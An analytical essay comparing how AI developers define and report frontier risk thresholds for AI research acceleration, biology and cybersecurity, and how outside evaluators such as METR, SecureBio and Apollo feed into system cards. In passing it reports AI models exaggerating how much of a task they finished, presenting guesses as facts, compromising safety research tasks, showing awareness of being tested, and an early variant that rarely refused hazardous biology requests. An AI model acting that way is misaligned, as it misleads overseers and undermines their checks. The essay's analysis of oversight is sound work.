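Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, offers a way to estimate the gap between High and a doubling. AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. Cotra estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the algorithms'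 speed-up. After allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra concludes that researchers would have to work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast. The figure today may be nearer 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Applying the same model to OpenAI's High threshold gives a much smaller effect. If each assistant does as much research work as the researcher it helps, the total amount of work doubles, and algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Cotra's figures imply that algorithms produced between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, so overall progress speeds up by only 21% to 28%. The calculation is crude, but it shows that an AI model could meet OpenAI's High threshold and still fall far short of the doubling that Anthropic requires.

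Mythos 5.2 would very probably be rated High under OpenAI's definition. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. METR suspects this was an overestimate. But even doubling their productivity would match giving every researcher a good assistant, and Mythos 5.2 is a stronger model.

It is harder to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra would meet Anthropic's threshold, because OpenAI's High rating covers everything from a modest speed-up to just under five times the 2024 pace, and Anthropic's threshold falls inside that range. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold has no figure, so the company's verdict can't be placed on the same scale.

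The definitions are therefore enough to explain why one headline is positive and the other negative. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging", and its openness is welcome, but OpenAI conceded less than Anthropic would have with the same admission. The evidence matters more for judging whether Anthropic applied its own definition correctly.

### Anthropic's case, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

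In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers and that its capabilities were "on the expected trendline of improvement". The September card gives more precise reasons, which it says are the same for both models. Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and the models were not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

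The strongest evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace Anthropic's research staff came from daily use. Staff found that the model often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished, and ignored important instructions. Anthropic also tested it on CoBench, a set of real faults from the company's past. The model receives the code, logs and internal messages from a certain date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, which suggests that the newest model was not far ahead of the others at this work.

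METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It also studied Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, sent the company a questionnaire and interviewed one of its staff. METR ran three tests of its own:

- In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks.
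- In Sunlight, where a model does open-ended research and writes a report, it performed below expert level.
- On a set of conceptual arguments, it was also below expert level.

METR concluded that the model was strongest where it could measure its success clearly and often, and weaker where it needed a researcher's judgment. So it probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would speed researchers up noticeably.

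In its summary, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. This is fair for the question of replacement. But METR did not try to estimate how much the model sped up research, and it noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. The findings therefore provide little evidence about whether progress had doubled.

Anthropic relied partly on its own version of Epoch AI's index to answer that question. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 159.46 for Mythos 5 and 160.73 for Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that the score was "on roughly the same trend we have seen since Claude Mythos Preview" and that it did not suggest further acceleration. But the threshold compares today's pace with the pace before AI contributed much, so a company could be well past a doubling and still see no further acceleration. The September summary has the same weakness,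 because it describes the model's effect on research as "in line with current trends".

Anthropic also gave a better argument, suggesting that Mythos Preview had raised the whole trend line once and that progress had since returned to its earlier rate. It admitted that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to detect very recent acceleration.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

On November 5, a few days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval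 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of this figure range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it.

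Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the verdict on Mythos 5.2, and in his heading he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. He cites METR's estimate of 1.9, possibly as much as 3. If progress at the company has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, he sees no good reason to treat the threshold as not reached.

The best reply uses the reasoning Anthropic had already set out for Mythos 5.1. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9 points at once. The year that includes that model will show 19 points of progress, or 1.9 times the old rate, even if the trend is equally steep before and after it. That single jump wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires a sustained change. The scores for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 don't show whether the faster progress is sustained, because they differ by 2.5 points over twelve weeks and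 each has a confidence interval about 9 to 11 points wide.

Anthropic can also point to the word "AI-attributable", which it used in the September card. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times, which is still inside METR's confidence interval. On Cotra's reading of the policy, however, the doubling only has to be plausibly attributable to AI, so AI need not account for all of it.

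Neither argument makes it easy to defend a clear "not met". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, months before Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's own figures were also close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an account of the study, reports that METR used figures from the private version of the August report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2".

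The estimate was so uncertain and so close to the threshold that the accurate verdict would have been that Anthropic could not rule out that its model had crossed it. OpenAI took that position on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities on August 7, weeks before it settled on a Critical rating and released the model in September. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would then have had to act as if its model had crossed the threshold. Such a verdict need not have caused alarm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold.

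The distinction still matters in practice because once a model is past this threshold, a Risk Report with important redactions needs outside review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR reviewed the August report anyway, but a finding that the threshold had been met would have made such reviews mandatory.

### How a threshold can move under a rating

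Ratings are also hard to compare over time because a company can change how it defines a threshold between one rating and the next. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The research threshold has risen a lot since 2025. It used to be the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Ruling that out would be much harder for Mythos 5.1, which is a stronger model. The threshold is now the ability to do the work of the entire research staff or to double progress, and Opus 4.6 would clearly fall below it.

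Anthropic still covers the misalignment risk from models that can do junior work, now under a separate threshold. But the meaning of "automated research: not met" has changed from one year to the next.

The newer wording also has advantages. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February argument for missing the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Under the current policy, acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic also now compares progress with the period before AI contributed much, which gives outsiders a number to argue about. METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.97 would be far less informative if the threshold were defined only as "dramatic".

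Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026. Earlier models would probably have received the same verdicts under the new wording, because Anthropic judged that even Mythos 5, a stronger model, fell short of the reworded threshold. But a small difference in wording could have changed the verdict on Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic released two weeks after the change and placed near the threshold.

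The difference from 2025 is larger. In 2025, a model met the higher weapons threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could give similar help to well-resourced attackers, so the model might well have met the 2025 threshold even though it fell short of CB-2.

Mowshowitz predicts that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act if a model is plainly dangerous but below the threshold. The history of CB-2 fits equally well with a more charitable explanation, that companies discover the faults in a definition when a model comes close to meeting it, so revisions tend to come just before difficult verdicts. Anthropic could remove most of the suspicion by giving the verdict under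 both the old and new wordings for the first model after a change.

### Comparing the biology ratings

All three companies have a threshold for helping people without specialist expertise to carry out a biological attack. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their leading models as having reached theirs, while Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own. The three definitions are more alike than the companies' definitions for AI research, but only two of them are close enough to compare.

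| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: CB-1 | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| Which weapons | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical and biological weapons that are not novel | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
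| What the model must do | Give meaningful help in creating the threat | Significantly help to make or obtain the weapon and use it | Help enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the card's definition | What people could do without generative AI |
| Can be compared with | CB-1, roughly | OpenAI's High, roughly | Neither |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both describe what a model can do for a beginner. CB-1 is somewhat stricter, since it includes using the weapon and requires the potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a beginner make a small amount of a known poison might therefore be High without meeting CB-1. If one model is rated High and another meets CB-1, that is still reasonable evidence that they have passed roughly similar thresholds, as long as the reader checks whether each company found the ability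 or only assumed it as a precaution.

Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on what attackers are likely to do. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known weapon from 1% to 2%. If ten novices a year try, the model adds one successful attempt every ten years on average. If nobody tries, it adds none. Each novice gets the same help in both cases, so the verdicts on High and CB-1 would be the same, but the expected harm would differ. A "not reached" rating for a Gemini model is therefore not evidence that it would help a novice less than Claude or GPT would.

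The companies' cybersecurity ratings are partly comparable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cybersecurity threshold, but the company uses two cybersecurity tiers in a separate framework it wrote to comply with AI laws. On September 1, it put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, which is for models that give meaningful technical help with attacks but still need people to complete large operations. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical cybersecurity rating.

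Anthropic's Tier 2 resembles OpenAI's Critical because both concern new kinds of attack without human help. But a Tier 2 model must conduct whole operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities, and adapt to keep its access, while a model can reach Critical just by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Some of the difference between the ratings may also come from differences between the models. Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" in Mythos 5.1, while Astra had taken control of a hardened operating system in OpenAI's tests. To find out how much of the difference comes from the models, an outside body would have to run both, without safeguards, on the same targets.

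## How disagreement is recorded and what a fuller summary would show

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research by July 2026, while Anthropic judged that they had not. Readers know about this disagreement because METR was free to publish its view, but disagreements inside a company are much harder for them to see.

### Who makes the decision

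At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decisions. These leaders also appoint the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair. The chair settles any decision within the group, so it can send up a single recommendation even when its members disagree. OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not require the chair to tell the public how the members were split.

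OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It promises to publish the scope of the tests, the results in each category, its reasons for releasing the model, and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". An objection that the leadership overruled was not decisive, so OpenAI could leave it out and still keep this promise.

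At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, but the company deliberately collects objections. For Claude Opus 4.6, it collected them from a team that criticised the other teams' reports.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as internal bodies that might review the company's response to an alert. A verdict such as "CCL not reached" doesn't show which council considered the model or whether its members agreed.

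### Dissent inside the companies

No system card from these companies is known to report a vote, a split or a named dissent among the people who decided a rating. OpenAI's group recommended "borderline medium" for GPT-4o's persuasion score, but "borderline" may mean only that the score was near the threshold, not that the group's members disagreed.

Anthropic came closer in 2025, when it published its pilot report on sabotage risk with two reviews, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned parts of the argument. Such criticism is useful even when everyone accepts the conclusion, because it shows which steps are weakest. But the reviews accompanied a separate report, so a reader of the system cards would not have come across them.

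The disagreement in the staff survey on Opus 4.6 was reported less well. Five of the 16 employees had first given a less reassuring answer, which only METR's review revealed. Checking odd answers is normal practice, but the first answers were also evidence, and Anthropic could have reported both the first and final counts in one sentence.

Some employees raise concerns in public. Forkast, a news site, reported that two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, had expressed deep concern that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Forkast described this as internal dissent, which may be too strong. OpenAI reports the decline in monitorability in the card's overview, and no rating covers it, so the researchers had no verdict to dissent from. They may just have thought the finding deserved more weight.

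US intelligence agencies have long allowed an agency that disagrees with a National Intelligence Estimate to have its view printed under its own name beside the majority's. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the majority's mistaken view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that a shorter public version, released the same month as the estimate, left out the names of the dissenting agencies and many of the caveats. The public version therefore made the agencies look more united than they were.

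### SecureBio's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra

Disagreement or bad news from an external evaluator is easier to trace because the evaluator may publish its own account. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on December 2, 2026, is a good test of how much of such an account appears at the top of a system card.

SecureBio received the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

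The versions it tested shared an underlying model but had different protections. Testers switch off OpenAI's outer filters to see how well the model's own refusals work.

With the filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in one hazardous class. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio thought this lowered the direct risk, but that someone could still apply the help to dangerous material. After OpenAI saw the preliminary findings, it supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the filters off. All the variants with production safeguards had refused every request.

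The filters would therefore have blocked an ordinary customer's dangerous requests even with the early variant, but its weakness mattered for anyone who could get past them. Suppose the filters miss 1% of 10,000 dangerous requests, so that 100 reach the model. About 98 of those succeed if the model refuses 2.1% of them, compared with 10 if it refuses 90%. Real layers are less independent, because one clever wording may defeat both, but the second layer still makes a large difference.

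The updated variant passed the same test that had exposed the problem, but this doesn't show that the repair works on similar requests outside that test. A perfect score also doesn't rule out occasional failures. If the test had 100 requests, a model that refuses 97% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 tries.

None of this affects OpenAI's High rating in biology, because that rating describes capability. SecureBio's capability results are consistent with leaving it unchanged. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on hard virology questions, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

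Mowshowitz lists the seven points in the overview of OpenAI's card, and none of them mentions SecureBio or its finding. The closest is the statement that OpenAI adjusted what both models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks fell. This could partly describe the same repair, but the early variant rarely refused, so nobody needed a jailbreak for it.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the new tests from the card's biology section and does not mention the finding either. But it quotes only selected passages, so OpenAI may have included the finding elsewhere in the section. Anyone who read only the overview had to wait for SecureBio's post, fifteen days after the release, to learn of it.

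OpenAI can fairly say that a problem it fixed before release doesn't belong among the seven most important points. But the finding would help a reader judge the safeguards, because it showed how much the protection had depended on the filters at one stage, and that an external evaluator had reported the weakness in time for OpenAI to act.

The card does include another outside verdict. According to Turner, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a version of the model that did not refuse. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. OpenAI quotes their overall judgment that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI was right to include this relevant evidence that the model is below Critical, though companies also have an incentive to publish favorable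 verdicts.

OpenAI decides how much space outside findings get. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports them in its cards "where possible and relevant", and it says outside tests supplement those under its own framework. The GPT-6 Astra card has about two pages on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment tests and less than a page on those by Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models. Forkast reports Apollo's finding that, at high reasoning effort, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples. That number would help a reader decide how far to trust the overview's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor.

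### What outside assessors may publish

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let external evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

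OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look during training, in tests and in the company's own use for signs that models try to subvert human control or the alignment of later models, and will study whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

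Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which may be the most useful of the terms. When an evaluator reports no sign of sabotage, readers cannot tell whether it searched everywhere or saw very little unless it is free to describe its access.

On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If OpenAI's next card mentions only that Apollo assessed the models, readers will need Apollo's own account to judge the assessment.

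Critics had already compared the agreements with a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and considers the planned investigations valuable. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

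Delay is a more ordinary limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is standard practice in computer security, and SecureBio's case shows why it makes sense, since OpenAI repaired the early variant before anyone outside knew of the weakness. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by only two and a half months, so a four-month study with a further wait before publication may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

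### Can outsiders check the claims?

Most readers will never have an evaluator's access, so they rely on what they can check in the card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's review, which compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed the documents but did not test the models.

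They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal test software or private methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test answers in training. But it had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

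Some of this is unavoidable. To reproduce a test of weapons knowledge, an outsider would need both the questions and a model that answers them, and a company should not give either to strangers. A trusted evaluator can repeat such a test in private. This excuse does not apply to ordinary coding or reasoning benchmarks.

Simula's more serious complaint is that Anthropic reports three poor results with little emphasis, under a reassuring headline. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm. The reviewers consider this presentation the clearest sign that the card makes the model look better than the evidence shows.

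The criticism is partly unfair, because Anthropic did report the decline on suicide and self-harm in its two-page summary. "Seven times" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Still, Anthropic considers sabotage of safety research a possible path to catastrophe in its own risk argument, so a large relative increase should appear near the "very low" rating, with an explanation of why the rating is still "very low".

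Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treats the pattern as an industry-wide problem.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the most direct legal rule on these summaries in the United States. When a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its own framework. It may publish these summaries in a system card.

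These duties are light. A company has to disclose how far the evaluators were involved, but the law does not separately require it to report what they concluded. The statement "SecureBio tested the model's biological capabilities" would come close to satisfying the duty on third parties, even without the result on refusals. The law also does not require a margin, a level of confidence or a record of dissent.

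A stronger provision of SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A headline that plainly contradicted the detailed findings could break this rule, but a rating of "low" would be hard to prove false because the company has not defined the word. The law therefore exposes companies to more legal risk for precise statements than for vague ones, which is a drawback for anyone who wants fuller summaries.

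SB 53 also helps dissenters inside large developers. These companies must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report serious dangers. They must also regularly update their officers and directors on those reports, but they don't have to tell the public.

The European Union asks companies for much more information, but most of it is not made public. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For each covered model, they send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises them. They must justify why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margins they used, and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. They must also explain important uncertainties, compare the risk with and without safeguards,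 and attach available reports from independent evaluators.

The code requires a company to publish only a summarised version, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must give a "high-level" account of the results and the protections, but the company may remove commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken the protections. European officials should therefore receive most of what a fuller public summary would need. A company's main extra work would be deciding what it can safely publish.

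### What a fuller summary would add

A better summary could keep the present rating and add a few facts that show how to read it. Companies and evaluators have already published an example of each:

| Addition | What a reader could judge | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Margin to the threshold | How easily the verdict could change | GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 on a biology test with a Critical threshold of 0.600 |
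| Confidence | How good the evidence is | Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" |
| Strongest contrary result | What a sceptic would point to | Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets |
| Dependence on safeguards | What would happen if protections failed | Without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers |
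| Outside dissent | Whether evaluators accept the verdict | METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold |
| Change since the last model | Which way the risk is moving | Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5.1 "low rather than very low" |

Only some of these disagreements appeared in a summary. The biology score and Irregular's result were in the body of OpenAI's card, and METR published its view separately.

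Companies could borrow the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to report how sure its authors are of a finding, which is separate from its terms for likelihood. Under the panel's guidance note (Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2010), authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both grades to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

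Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" misalignment risk in August 2026 would have been much clearer if the company had rated risk and confidence separately. Under the panel's scheme, it could have written "very low risk, medium confidence" or "low risk, high confidence", and readers would have known whether the risk had grown or the company had become less certain of its rating.

The agreement grade would also give disagreement a fixed place in the summary. Anyone applying it to AI would need to be careful, because the panel draws on a large scientific literature, while a model may have three or four outside evaluators who saw much the same data from the same company. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among research groups that worked independently.

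A summary is only as reliable as the test results behind it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), developed with experts from companies, governments and universities, proposes a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests. Under this standard, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how many questions it has, which version of the model took it, and whether safeguards were on. The developer should also report the uncertainty in the scores, a comparison with human performance and, if there is one, the score that would signal a dangerous capability. Finally, the developer should explain how the results led to its conclusion and what results would have changed it.

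The last requirement would answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher result would have met the threshold for CB-2. It would also show where a margin can't yet be given. In one of the new tests that Turner quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks. OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for a worrying result on that test, so a summary should list the margin as "unknown".

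### One headline rewritten

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra opens with the determination that the model meets the "High threshold for Biological and Chemical capabilities". A version of about 100 words might run as follows:

> GPT-6.2 Astra meets our High threshold in biology and chemistry, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. We judge with medium confidence that it is below Critical. Two outside experts found it weak at inventing new threats, but it rebuilt published biological AI tools and sometimes exceeded the published results. It is about as capable in biology as GPT-6 Astra. These findings describe the model without safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version, with our filters off, refused only 2% of one class of hazardous request. An updated version refused them all, as did every version with the filters on.

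The words "medium confidence" are a placeholder for a judgment that only OpenAI can make. That level would be believable, since Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident" that it doesn't.

The summary doesn't show how close GPT-6 Astra's scores came to the indicative thresholds OpenAI set for its Critical biology tests. OpenAI could add the score that came closest to its threshold, and the threshold itself, in about a dozen words.

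### Objections

Length is the easiest objection to answer. OpenAI rates three categories, so the additions would take about 300 words. The overview of GPT-6 Astra was already roughly 800 words long. A reader in a hurry could stop after the first sentence, which would still contain the rating. A useful qualification can also be short. The first point in OpenAI's overview of GPT-5.6 called the models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" and qualified that claim in the same sentence.

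The risk of gaming is more serious. A company could pick a weak result as its "strongest" contrary evidence, report the margin on whichever test looked best, or drop a row when the news was bad. Fixed rows would help with the last problem, because readers would notice a gap. An external evaluator could choose the contrary result, which METR's access at Anthropic would make practical, and the company could name the test for the margin before running it. Companies could still spin their results, but critics would be able to check the specific claims.

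Margins also have a weakness that no rule removes. If a test has stopped measuring real danger, a small gap on it would look precise but mean little. Explaining each test's relevance, as STREAM calls for, would expose some of these cases but make the detailed section longer.

The worry about attackers deserves the most care, since a summary that listed untested safeguards or working jailbreaks would do harm. The rewritten headline does reveal that the filters provided most of the protection in an early version, but OpenAI had supplied a version that refused without the filters before SecureBio published this. SecureBio's order is a sound rule for the rest, with the company told first, the fix tested next and the public told last.

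Companies can also publish a judgment without its details. OpenAI printed the two pandemic experts' verdict but withheld everything they had asked the model, because the specifics could have drawn attention to dangerous ideas. It likewise withheld the names of the products that GPT-6 Astra broke into. SB 53 allows redactions for public safety, but the developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. If a company had to leave a row of the summary blank for public safety, it could print that reason in the row.
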